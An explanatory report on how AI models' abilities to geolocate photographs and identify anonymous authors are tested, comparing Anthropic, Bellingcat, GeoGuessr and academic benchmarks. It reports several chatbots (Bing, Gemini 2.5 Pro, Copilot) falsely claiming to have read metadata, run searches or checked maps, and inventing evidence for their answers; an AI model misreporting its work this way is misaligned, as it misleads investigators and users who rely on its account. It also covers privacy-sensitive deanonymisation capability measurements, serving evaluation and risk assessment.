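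Sometimes the results themselves suggest that many answers are missing. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* reports that Gemini 3 Flash placed 21% of a set of Flickr photographs within 25 km of where they were taken and only 29% within 2,000 km. A model that finds the right city that often should rarely get the continent wrong, and in Shi and colleagues' test the same model placed 95% of photographs within 2,500 km. The 29% figure is most likely so low because the model often gave no usable answer. A careful report therefore gives both the share of photographs answered and the accuracy over the whole set.

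### Anthropic's test with 6,000 photographs

In September 2026, Anthropic published the largest recent test by a developer. It used 6,000 photographs with precise coordinates from YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr pictures. Anthropic filtered out pictures that nobody could locate, such as drawings and extreme close-ups, and sampled by continent. The models received one still image at a time, with no metadata, web search or other tools.

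| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Kimi K3 is a Chinese model with open weights, which means that anyone can download and run it. It had the same median error as Sonnet 5, about 385 km, so half of each model's guesses were within that distance of the right place. But Kimi K3 placed about 1,000 of the 6,000 photographs within 1 km, while Sonnet 5 placed only about 590. Kimi K3 was therefore more precise when it recognised a place, but fewer of its guesses were between 1 km and 385 km away.

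The comparison with Opus 5 is more worrying because Kimi K3, an open model, was nearly as good at finding the exact place where a person took a photograph. Opus 5's median error is less than half of Kimi K3's, but its share of guesses within 1 km is only 1.3 percentage points higher, so comparing only the medians would hide how close the two models are on this task. Kimi K3's developer can't withdraw the model or block misuse once people have downloaded it.

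With 6,000 photographs, chance can shift each of these shares by about one percentage point in either direction. The difference between the two Mythos models at 1 km is smaller than that, so it could be due to chance, while the difference between Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 is much too large for that. Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, an interactive chart of the results, includes 95% confidence intervals for the medians.

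The photographs have been public for years, so some may be in the models' training data, but Anthropic reports a similar distribution of results on newer photographs.

Banning tools prevents models from looking up answers, but the resulting figures probably understate what a user with a search engine could achieve. In Shi and colleagues' test, web search alone helped GPT-5-mini find the exact spot slightly more often, but the share of photographs it placed within 25 km fell from 39% to 38%. When the model also had GeoTrace's structured instructions, the share was 48%. Search seems to help mainly when a model already has good clues and a sensible procedure for following them up. Jay and colleagues found that GPT-4o's median error rose from 197 to 368 km after it saw reverse image search results from Google Lens, many of which were irrelevant.

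### How the choice of photographs changes the score

Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% of Shi and colleagues' photographs within 1 km of their true location and 58.5% within 25 km. Its median error was 9.2 km, even though the photographs had no landmarks. Mythos Preview's median error in Anthropic's test was four times as large, but results from different tests can't be put into one ranking. In Shi and colleagues' test, Gemini-3-Flash could search the web and followed GeoTrace, and the photographs were all taken outdoors, 38% of them in North America.

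Three of the 2025 studies included Gemini 1.5 Pro, so readers can compare results from roughly the same model to see how much the photographs matter. The 2025 studies are otherwise mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

| Photographs | Study | Result for Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level images with clear clues | Li and colleagues | median error 3.5 km |
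| Places of interest in the US, many indoors | Li and colleagues | median error 110 km |
| Random Street View images near cities | Jay and colleagues | median error 287 km |
| Street-level images from around the world | Grainge and colleagues | 10% within 100 km |
| Flickr photographs (Im2GPS3k) | Grainge and colleagues | 15% within 1 km |
| Pictures resembling social media posts | Grainge and colleagues | 50% within 1 km |

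Differences between the photographs don't explain the entire spread in results, because the researchers also used different prompts, and Li and colleagues' medians may cover only photographs for which the model gave a location. Still, in one study, with the same prompt, the model placed a tenth of one set of photographs within 100 km and half of another set within 1 km.

Grainge and colleagues' best result was on pictures resembling social media posts, 61% of which GPT-4.1 located to within 1 km. Readable text is one likely reason, since about 85% of these pictures contained some. Text such as shop signs seems a simpler explanation than the one they suggest, that models are better at locating people's surroundings than places in general. A selfie without any text is probably much less likely to be located than the 61% implies.

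Accuracy also depends on how many other people have photographed the place. Haas and colleagues trained a second model, PIGEOTTO, on 4.5 million pictures from Flickr and Wikipedia. Its median error was similar on YFCC4k, a set of Flickr photographs (383 km), and GWS15k, a set of Street View images (415 km), but it placed 10.4% of the Flickr photographs within 1 km and only 0.7% of the Street View images. In the four Flickr test sets, between 58% and 77% of the photographs were taken within 100 metres of a picture in the training data, compared with 8% for GWS15k. People on Flickr tend to photograph the same places, while Street View cars also drive down roads that nobody else photographs. Anthropic's pictures also come from Flickr, so the share placed within 1 km would probably be much lower for random roads.

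Rural places are harder to locate from photographs than cities. PIGEON, the model that Haas and colleagues trained on Street View, had a median error of 44 km overall but less than 10 km in the most densely populated fifth of locations. Accuracy also varies by region. Li and colleagues found that the best models of 2025 almost always named the right country for pictures from North America, Russia and Australia, but did worse in places that are presumably rarer in their training data. A test that samples by continent, as Anthropic's does, may therefore give a lower score than one that uses the photographs a typical American user posts.

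Newer models' accuracy still varies between sets of photographs. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* reports that GPT-5.2 placed 38% of the photographs in Im2GPS3k within 25 km of where they were taken, and 18% of those in EarthWhere.

Most of these sets weren't designed to measure danger to individuals. Luo and colleagues tried to measure it with DoxBench, a set of 500 iPhone photographs that they took in six parts of California, including more than 100 staged selfies and similar scenes. They sorted the pictures by sensitivity. The first level shows a recognisable person away from home, the second a home or its immediate surroundings without a person, and the third a recognisable person in such a setting. The average share of pictures that models placed within 564 metres fell by 11 percentage points from the first level to the second, and by another 3 points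 from the second to the third. The average was only 3.5% for a separate group of pictures, where the clues were in reflections on car bodies or glass. The photographs that could do most harm were harder to locate than the others, so an average over the whole set overstates the risk to people at home. DoxBench covers only California, however, where models do unusually well.

Progress is easiest to see on photographs that researchers have used for years, such as the Im2GPS3k set. According to *SpotAgent* (2026), a specialised method from 2017 placed 7% of these photographs within 1 km of where they were taken, and Img2Loc, a system from 2024, placed 15%. Grainge and colleagues measured 19% for GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model. Some of this improvement may come from models having trained on the photographs, a possibility that led Li and colleagues to avoid Im2GPS3k.

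### Comparing models with people

Anthropic concluded from its test that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". It had no human results for its own photographs, so it used GeoGuessr players' results from Haas and colleagues, who had entered PIGEON in 458 matches in 2023. Players in the Champion Division, the top 0.01%, had a median error of 151 km, compared with 174 km in the Master Division and 1,714 km in the Gold Division. By this standard, both Mythos models are far better than Champion Division players, and Opus 5 is about as good as Master Division players.

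But the players could turn and move around in Street View scenes, while the models got one still picture. That gave the players a considerable advantage. When Haas and colleagues gave an early version of PIGEON one view of each place instead of four, its median error rose from 61 to 131 km.

Other differences favoured the models. GeoGuessr rounds get harder as a match goes on, and PIGEON's error was higher in the matches than the 44 km it had on a separate sample of Street View locations. The players would presumably also have done better than 151 km on that sample. Players also had to hurry, because they may have only 15 seconds left once the opponent has guessed. Anthropic's Flickr pictures probably show well-photographed places more often than Street View does. There is no way to calculate whether these differences cancel out.

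Jay and colleagues had already used the same figures to make a similar claim in February 2025. They reported that a model that could look around in Street View needed only three views to "surpass experts", meaning the champions in Haas and colleagues' paper. But all their images came from near cities of at least 50,000 people, and PIGEON's results suggest that the task is much easier there.

Borrowing figures for ordinary people is no safer. The eight volunteers in Jay and colleagues' study, most of whom had hardly played GeoGuessr, had a median error of 3,737 km. Luo and colleagues paid 268 non-experts to locate the photographs in their study, and the median error was only 37 km, probably mostly because the photographs all came from California. People vary a lot even on similar images. *GeoAgent* (2026) had six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience play 380 Street View rounds,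 and their average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 km. Such baselines can support the claim that models beat most people, but not that they beat the best players.

A fairer comparison tests people and models on the same locations. Mao and colleagues gave 23 models 42 rounds from the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cup finals. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770 points. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352. It scored zero in two rounds because it used up its 40 steps without answering, but it averaged 4,570 on the other 40 rounds, still below the finalists. When it could turn and zoom but not move along the road, its average rose to 4,646, which was also below theirs.

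This comparison is also somewhat uneven. The finalists had one minute per round and a map to place their guess on, while the models had more time but had to state coordinates from memory. Taking the better of two guesses also makes the human score higher than a single finalist's would be.

Claude Fable 5 averaged 4,937 points on the 24 rounds it answered, better than the finalists' average over all 42. However, it scored zero in the other 18, in 15 of them because it ran out of steps. If those 18 were harder, its average on the 24 it answered overstates its skill. The researchers could check this by comparing it with the finalists on the same 24 rounds.

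PIGEON outperformed GeoGuessr's Champion Division in 2023 and won all six games against one of the world's best professionals, but it was a specialised model trained on 100,000 locations from the game. For general-purpose models, Anthropic's phrase is plausible but unproven, because Mao and colleagues didn't test the Mythos models and Anthropic didn't test any people. Even a clear win over the finalists would only show that a model is better than a person with one minute and no search engine, and investigators at Bellingcat don't work under those limits.

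## How professional investigators test the same ability

Investigators have to find the right place, not just get closer than an opponent as GeoGuessr players do. Bellingcat, the open-source investigation group, has been testing AI models on this task since 2023. Its latest report, *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), concludes that humans remain necessary, although its figures are close to those that led Anthropic to describe its models as almost superhuman. The conclusions differ mainly because the two organisations judge answers by different standards.

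### What investigators have to deliver

Bellingcat's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?* explains that investigators often know the city or region before they start. They need to narrow it down to an exact spot, so a guess within 25 km, which academic tests count as finding the city, may add nothing to what they already know.

Investigators also need evidence that others can check. Talreja and colleagues give the example of Frederick Cook, who claimed in 1906 to be the first person to climb Denali, in Alaska, and offered a photograph, supposedly of the summit, as proof. In 1956 Bradford Washburn published evidence that the photograph showed a different mountain. Others could check this by comparing the photograph with the mountain themselves.

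Sometimes the evidence isn't good enough, and then the correct finding is "not established". A test can reward this by deducting points for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and no answer earns nothing. For a model that is right with probability p:

expected score = p − c · (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). If a false location does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, c is 9, and the model should answer only when p is above 90%. Most geolocation tests deduct nothing for mistakes, so c is 0 and guessing never scores worse than not answering.

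### Bellingcat's tests from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 Dennis Kovtun, a fellow at Bellingcat, tested Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, two early chatbots that accepted images. He removed the metadata from his photographs, told the chatbots the city and date, and asked for exact coordinates. For a picture of Edmonton's city hall, which has a glass pyramid for a roof, Bing named a bridge about 1.5 km away. Both chatbots found the building only after Kovtun described the roof. Neither could identify a nearby shopping centre from the company logos on its front, and Bing mistook the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation's logo for Netflix's or Stack Overflow's.

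For a street corner in Ottawa, Bing gave coordinates about 200 metres from the right place. Anthropic's test would have counted this as a success within 1 km, and GeoGuessr would have deducted less than one point out of 5,000. But Bing already had the name of the city, and its evidence was made up. It cited metadata that the file did not contain, including the camera model and whether the flash had fired, and linked to a Flickr album that did not exist. Kovtun pointed out that he could tell which answers were nearly right only because he already knew the places. An investigator trying to locate an unknown photograph would not have that knowledge.

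Bellingcat ran its next, much larger test in June 2025. It gave 20 models 25 of its staff's own holiday photographs, for a total of 500 tests, and ran the same photographs through Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. Investigators already use Lens, so the comparison shows whether a model adds anything to their existing tools. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens, and all the other models did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025).

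Bellingcat's reports name different winners. Postma and Ramalho give "GPT 4o-mini", but the earlier *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, written two months after the test, gives o4-mini-high, a different OpenAI model with a similar name. The winner was almost certainly o4-mini-high, since CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) also lists it among the models that beat Lens, along with o3 and o4-mini.

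In August 2025 Bellingcat repeated the test with 24 models. It left out five of the 25 photographs because it had published them in its June article, and models might have found them there. Bellingcat scored each answer from 0 to 10. A 10 meant that the model had correctly named a place as specific as a neighbourhood, trail or landmark, and a 0 meant that it had made no attempt. "I don't know" therefore received the lowest score, even though investigators sometimes have to give that answer.

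Google's AI Mode, a search product, did best. OpenAI's new GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in its "Thinking" mode. When shown a city street with skyscrapers in the background, o4-mini-high named the street, while GPT-5 Thinking chose the wrong country. Another photograph showed a hotel and a Ferris wheel among the dunes at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. Only AI Mode named the town. Most older models recognised the country but picked Scheveningen, a resort whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier, and GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro picked a beach in France.

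Bellingcat used 20 photographs, too few for small differences between models to mean much, and GPT-5 Pro was tested on only the five hardest. Bellingcat also tested products, which can differ from the models they run on. AI Mode ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 but beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with Deep Research, another Google product. Investigators can also lose access to a product's models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it stopped letting users choose o4-mini-high, the June winner.

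### The 2026 test and its new score

Postma and Ramalho made the October 2026 test harder. They used 52 photographs that nobody had published online, included more difficult scenes, and asked for a single set of coordinates. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral, as well as the open-weight model Kimi and the commercial service GeoSeer. They also tested GeoCLIP, a model built only for geolocation.

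Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photographs within 1 km of the true location, and the most accurate placed more than half within 25 km. Missing answers distort many academic results but had little effect here. GeoSeer refused to locate four photographs, Mistral's model refused one, Kimi gave no coordinates for one, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on one.

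Postma and Ramalho reported the GeoGuessr score but, because it barely separates close guesses, added a Mean Log Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the logarithm of the error. Going from 5 km to 500 metres earns as much as going from 500 km to 50 km. A simple formula of this type is:

score = 100 · log₁₀(20,000 / d) / 6

where d is the error in kilometres. The constants are only an illustration and may differ from Bellingcat's. They give 0 points for an error of 20,000 km, about the largest possible on Earth, and 100 points for an error of 20 metres. Each tenfold improvement is worth about 17 points.

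A logarithmic score can reverse a ranking. In the earlier GeoGuessr example, one imaginary model always misses by 5 km, while the other misses by 0.5 km in 99 cases and by 2,000 km in one. The first model is slightly ahead on the GeoGuessr score, but the second is far ahead on the logarithmic score, by 76 to 60. This is because averaging logarithms amounts to using the geometric mean of the errors, which is 0.54 km for the second model, although its ordinary average error is more than 20 km.

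This suits an investigator who needs the last few kilometres, but it also means the score penalises wild guesses very lightly. An investigator who publishes 99 correct locations and one that is 2,000 km off has a serious problem. Like the GeoGuessr score, the new score depends only on distance, so it cannot reward a model for recognising when it cannot identify a location.

Postma and Ramalho cite these errors as the reason to keep humans involved. They accept that the best models narrow down a location faster than a person could "under specific conditions", and they report promising early results with tools that Bellingcat is developing for AI agents. But no model came close to finding the exact spot every time. They consider this especially important because Anthropic had tested geolocation as a step in choosing military targets, where a wrong location can kill people.

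The test supports the view that somebody has to check a model's answers. It doesn't show that the person checking will catch the mistakes, or how often investigators working alone would have found the exact spot. To find out, Bellingcat could give the same photographs to investigators alone, models alone, and investigators using models, and measure each group's time and errors.

### Explanations that others can check

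Distance scores don't measure whether a model can justify its answer. Talreja and colleagues tested this with GeoRC, a set of 800 explanations by three of the world's best GeoGuessr players, including Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion. The explanations cover 500 Street View scenes. All three players explained the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves.

Georgia Tech, the university behind the project, reports that the best model named the right country 90% of the time and the experts 96%. Knowing the country would rarely be enough for an investigator. Talreja and colleagues give more detailed figures of 97.3%, 96.7% and 90.0% for the three experts and 91.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the best model did slightly better than one of the experts. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the experts' percentages seem to cover only the 150 shared scenes, and the experts could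 sometimes use a compass that the models did not have. Casapu thinks that only a handful of players can still beat some of the top models.

The models' explanations were weaker than their answers. To score them, the researchers had a language model compare each explanation with an expert's, point by point. In this test, precision measures how well the model's points match the expert's, and recall measures how many of the expert's points the model covers. For each explanation, the two are combined as follows:

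F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

When the researchers compared the experts with one another, the average F1 was 57 out of 100. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached 44, although it named the right country only 78% of the time. The models best at finding the country were therefore not the best at explaining their answers. Gemini 3 Pro almost matched the experts' precision (52 against 55), but its recall was far lower (38 against 65), so its main weakness seems to be leaving out clues.

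The researchers also had a language model write explanations from the name of the place alone, and these scored 18. Explanations from Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model that did see the pictures, were little better, scoring 24.

The gap between 44 and 57 is a rough measure. A model can give a good explanation based on clues the expert did not mention and still score low. The automatic scores also differed from human graders' scores by about 12 points on a typical explanation, though some of these errors should cancel out in the average.

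Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a Czech road in Germany because of a roadside post that it described as the German standard. It correctly placed another scene in Ukraine but claimed to have confirmed the village on Google Maps, which it could not use. James Hays, one of the researchers, says in Georgia Tech's article that invented details often fit a correct guess, which he takes as a sign that models add their reasons after guessing.

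An invented clue doesn't lower the score in a distance test if the location is right. But readers of a published investigation who look for the clue and don't find it have good reason to reject the whole finding, even though the location is correct.

CJR describes a more extreme case from 2025, in a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Microsoft's Copilot claimed to have read a photograph's metadata, run several reverse image searches and used a Bellingcat tool that analyses shadows. It concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The picture came from an earthquake in Myanmar, and the file contained no metadata.

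Some professionals nevertheless find models' explanations useful. Postma told CJR that models help him interpret details he might not immediately notice. Mike Caulfield, who studies online information, treats a model's reasoning as a first draft, useful because it provides a clue "you can go verify". A model that suggests one good clue among several bad ones may therefore be helpful, but GeoRC's score does not measure this because it compares the whole explanation with an expert's.

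### Dating a photograph

Investigators often need to work out when a photograph was taken, which they call *chronolocation*, as well as where. *NewsRECON* (2026) mentions exposing pictures shared out of context and identifying evidence of war crimes as reasons to establish the time and place of news images.

Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, wrote in April 2025 that models had "improved dramatically" since 2023 at locating and dating images (quoted in Willison, 2025), but he gave no figures. In the Tow Center's test, chatbots were worse at dating images than at locating them, and a wrong place often led to a wrong date. They could also misdate an image they had located correctly, as when most recognised the Vatican in a May 2025 photograph of Pope Leo XIV but mistook him for one of his predecessors.

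Location and date also depend on each other in the geometry of shadows. The earlier formula for latitude φ at noon, with the sun at height θ and declination δ, can be rearranged to give the declination and therefore the time of year:

δ = φ + θ − 90°

Suppose an investigator knows that a photograph comes from a place at 45° N, and that a post's noon shadow is as long as the post. Then θ is 45° and δ is 0°, so the date is close to 20 March or 23 September. The shadow can't show which, because the sun passes through each declination twice a year, so the investigator has to look at leaves, clothing or a poster. The precision of the estimate depends on the season. Around the equinoxes, δ changes by about 0.4° a day, so an error of 1° in the sun's height shifts the estimated date by two or three days. Around a solstice, δ changes so slowly that the same error can shift the estimated date by more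 than two weeks.

If the investigator has the wrong latitude, the date will be wrong too. *GT-Loc* (Shatwell, Dave and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about brightness, shadows and seasonal changes, which indicate different times in different places. Its system therefore predicts the hour, month and location together. It also treats time as a cycle, so December counts as close to January.

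Other researchers test models on longer periods. *A Matter of Time* (Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer, 2025) tests 37 models on more than 10,000 images with known dates and develops a method for estimating the year from a model's internal representations. *Seeing Time* (Zhou, Qing and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models rely on shortcuts such as a picture's colours. A model that associates faded colours with the past could score well on an archive of old photographs, but a filter could mislead it. These tests are further from investigative work than Bellingcat's geolocation tests, because knowing the year does little to help an investigator establish whether a photograph predates last week's attack.

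### Testing whole investigations

An investigation also involves finding the original picture, identifying who took it, comparing sources and deciding whether they support a claim. No established public benchmark seems to measure how well models carry out all of these steps. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, cites separate systems for collecting material, analysing it and detecting disinformation.

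The Tow Center's test covers several of the steps. Its researchers gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked for the location, the date and the photographer. Only 14 of 280 answers, or 5%, got all three right. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter. However, news organisations had published all the pictures, so a fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search. Most of the chatbots instead searched for a written description of the picture, which could fit many other photographs. The low score therefore shows mainly that they lacked reverse image search or did not use it, and is weaker evidence of how well they can deduce a location.

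The answers also show how one misleading clue can spoil an investigation. A photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia showed a person in a "Venice Beach" T-shirt. Grok identified the European number plates and buildings but gave too much weight to the shirt and placed the flood in Venice, Italy. Perplexity used many of the same clues, searched for photographers who had covered the Valencia flood, and got everything right. This was the only one of the ten photographs for which it did so.

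Academic datasets often make the task easier than a real investigation. *NewsRECON* criticises earlier tests in which a model only had to choose from a short list of dates and places, while an investigator faces an almost unlimited number. *Image, Tell me your story!* (2024) used pictures that fact-checkers had already investigated, and asked for the source, date, location and motive. The researchers did not test human experts but assumed they would score close to 100%, because the correct answers came from experts' investigations. But fact-checkers presumably publish the cases they solve more often than those they give up on, so this assumption may overestimate how well people do on new cases.

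If researchers build a test only from solved cases, "not established" is never the right answer. Some researchers also forbid it. *M4FC* (2025), a fact-checking dataset, includes the useful task of checking a claimed location against a map or satellite image. But its prompt for the final verdict on a claim tells the model not to respond with "not enough information". This simplifies scoring but rules out an answer that professional fact-checkers sometimes have to give.

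Mao and colleagues tested another part of an investigator's work, looking around for evidence that isn't visible at first. Besides locating Street View scenes, models had to find nearby objects, read signs or count things along a route. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, answered only 35% of these 80 questions correctly. Skill at recognising places is a poor guide to how well a model searches for missing evidence. Claude Opus 4.8, the best at giving coordinates, answered 26% correctly. GPT-5.4 came third on one of the two sets of coordinate tasks but tied for 18th of 23 models at finding objects.

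Puzzles for human investigators could provide a more realistic test. Bellingcat has published 114 of them on its challenge website, in categories such as chronolocation, satellite imagery, munitions, transport and audio analysis. In one, the solver has to work out the smallest explosive charge that could have caused some damage. But the site explains the official solutions, so newer models may have seen them in training. Researchers would need new puzzles, ideally including some with too little evidence to solve.

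### Why the conclusions differ

The following table compares three tests by investigators, journalists and GeoGuessr experts with Anthropic's.

| | Postma and Ramalho | CJR | Talreja and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Unpublished, many of them hard | Published news photographs | Street View scenes | Public Flickr photographs |
| Sample size | 52 | 10 | 500 | 6,000 |
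| Tools | In-house tools in a separate trial | Web search | None | None |
| Measure | Distance, with two scores | Place, date and photographer all correct | Right country; match with an expert's explanation | Median distance; share within 1 km |
| Human comparison | General remark about speed | What a fact-checker could find | Experts on the same scenes | GeoGuessr players on other scenes |
| Effect of a wild guess on the result | Lowers the average score | Same as no answer | Counts as a wrong country | Same as any miss beyond the median |

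None of these results penalizes a model more for a confident mistake than for admitting it does not know. Outside the test, such a mistake can damage an investigator's reputation or, in a military setting, lead to deaths.

Bellingcat's finding that several models placed at least 10 of 52 photographs within 1 km may sound much worse than Anthropic's results, but 10 of 52 is 19%, and Anthropic's two best models placed 23.1% and 23.7% within that distance. With so few photographs, chance alone could explain the difference. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the share a model would achieve on many similar photographs:

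(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 10/52, n is 52 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 11% to 32%, which easily includes Anthropic's figures. Only a count of about 6 or fewer, or 19 or more, would clearly have conflicted with them. The true shares could still differ, because a model with a true share of 12% and one with 30% could both plausibly get 10 of the 52 photographs right.

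Bellingcat's results look slightly better than Anthropic's on median error, Anthropic's main measure. A model that places more than half of the photographs within 25 km has a median error below 25 km, compared with 37 km for Anthropic's best model. Chance could explain this difference too, since the smallest possible majority, 27 of 52 photographs, has a 95% interval of 39% to 65%. Still, Bellingcat could also have announced that models were beating the best players if it had used Anthropic's standard, the 151 km median of GeoGuessr's Champion Division. Postma and Ramalho instead noticed how many photographs the models had failed to place exactly.

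Both descriptions can be accurate. A system that locates half of random holiday photographs to within 37 km does what very few people can, but it misses by more than 1 km about three times out of four. The 37 km result matters more to someone who wants to hide which country they are in, while the 1 km result matters more to an investigator who already knows the city.

The models and photographs differ as well. Anthropic's best results came from its Mythos models, while Bellingcat singled out Opus and Fable. Bellingcat's pictures had never been online, but Anthropic's had been public for years. The results don't contradict each other, but the similar percentages don't prove that the models are equally good.

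Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues report in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* that the best models found the "exact position" of 66% of 100 unpublished photographs, but they count an answer as exact if it names the right city. Nearly all of their percentages are multiples of 1/41, which suggests that the scores cover only about 41 of the photographs. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for the 66% figure would be about 51% to 78%.

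An even smaller test shows how much results can depend on single photographs. In November 2026, the Chinese news organisation 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) published *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), on whether AI had overtaken people at geolocation. Its fact-checkers gave six AI tools ten private photographs from ten countries. ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km. Gemini's was 259 km, although it placed five photographs within 25 km. With ten photographs, the median is the average of the fifth and sixth smallest errors, so a sixth answer within 25 km would have brought Gemini's median below 25 km. The GeoGuessr score produced a different winner, GeoSeer, with the Chinese chatbot Doubao second, because they made fewer large errors, although ChatGPT was more precise on most of the pictures. The Paper warned that it had run each test only once and that the results might be due to chance.

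Its fact-checkers had also rated the difficulty of each photograph. They rated a photograph of a street next to the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles the easiest, because it showed a landmark and a legible bus stop sign. But it came only seventh in the tools' combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. The tools did best on a photograph from Spain that the fact-checkers had given a middling rating, and all six placed it within 1 km. So the harder photographs that Bellingcat's investigators choose may not be equally hard for a model.

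## Measuring whether a model can name an author or link accounts

A guess about who wrote a text is easy to score because it is either right or wrong, whereas a guess about where a photograph was taken can be nearly right. Comparing scores across tests is harder, because 50% accuracy can be unimpressive or alarming depending on how many people the model had to choose from.

### Three tasks with different odds

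The simplest task is to choose from a list. AIDBench, a 2024 benchmark, gave models a text along with several others and asked which of them was by the same author. It also showed models pairs of texts and asked whether one person had written both. The texts were emails, blog posts, reviews, articles and research papers, and the models of the time did well above chance. But random guessing is already right 10% of the time with ten candidates, and 50% of the time with pairs if half of them have a single author. The tester also knows that the real author is on the list, which someone trying to identify a stranger usually doesn't.

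In the second task, the tester gives the model an account from one collection and asks which account in a second collection belongs to the same person. With 10,000 candidates, a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If the person has no account in the second collection, the model should choose none.

The third task gives the model a text and no list of candidate authors. A random guess would almost never be right, although a model can improve its odds by naming a prominent person who writes about the subject.

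The third task, matching two collections, has the worst odds, but it isn't always the hardest. A model without search tools can only name people it learned about in training, so an obscure forum user may be safe from it. But when somebody gives a model two collections that both include that user, all the evidence is in its input, so it can link the accounts even if the user wasn't in its training data.

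### Naming the writer of a single text

In April 2026, Kelsey Piper tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a column she had not published, and it recognised the writing as hers. This showed that a model could do the third task for at least one person. Piper has published a great deal, so her test gave little idea of how many other people a model could name. In November, Desai and colleagues measured this with 18,677 texts of six kinds.

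The researchers removed bylines and other direct identifiers from each text, then gave each model one text and asked for the author's name, the evidence for it and a confidence level. The models had no web access, no candidate list and no other samples of the person's writing. The researchers avoided chat apps, which can reveal the user's identity to the model. In an early run, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, gave the model the account holder's email address, and the model quoted it when naming the author of a text the account holder had written.

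The largest set is 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. One of the paper's authors had access to these reviews because he helped run the conference, and he ran the tests on them alone so that his colleagues never saw them. Six people contributed another 398 private reviews. The remaining texts were public but appeared after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has open weights. This table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person.

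| Texts | Number | Fable | Opus | Argon | Sol | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Other private reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Public reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| arXiv papers on language technology | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
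| Reddit comments (username) | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

The researchers did not run Gemini 4 Carbon on the ICML reviews, but it came within about two points of Argon on everything else. Fable 5.2 did best on all six kinds of text, though it ran at a higher effort setting than Opus, Argon and Sol, which probably widened its lead.

The ICML result is the most impressive. Even a model given the list of 3,342 reviewers would be right only 0.03% of the time if it picked one at random. The 55.4% includes answers with abbreviated first names or missing middle names. Counting only exact matches, the figure is 50.1%.

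The other rows need more careful interpretation. The 56% for the second set of private reviews is based on only six people, and two of them, both senior researchers, wrote most of the reviews. Opus named those two on 66% of their ordinary reviews, but the other four on only 23% of theirs. For the papers, naming any one co-author counted as a success, which makes the task easier.

The score for public reviews is low largely because AI wrote many of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-written. Fable named the reviewer for 3.5% of those and 39% of the rest. It named the reviewer for 78% of the 90 reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals, whose reviewers are often prominent experts.

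### What gives an author away

The models' explanations usually mention both content and style. One reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* described themselves as primarily a wellbeing researcher, discussed a specialist question about whether economic growth makes people happier, and used British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. Fable named the right person from these clues, with a stated confidence of only 27%.

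Some texts contained much stronger clues, because reviewers sometimes cite their own papers and Desai and colleagues left those citations in. Fable named the reviewer in 80% of the public reviews with a self-citation and 17% of those without. The researchers did not make this comparison for the ICML reviews because it would have required new ethics approval. But only 106 of the 1,559 public reviews contained a self-citation, so unless self-citations were far more common at ICML, they can't account for most of the 55%.

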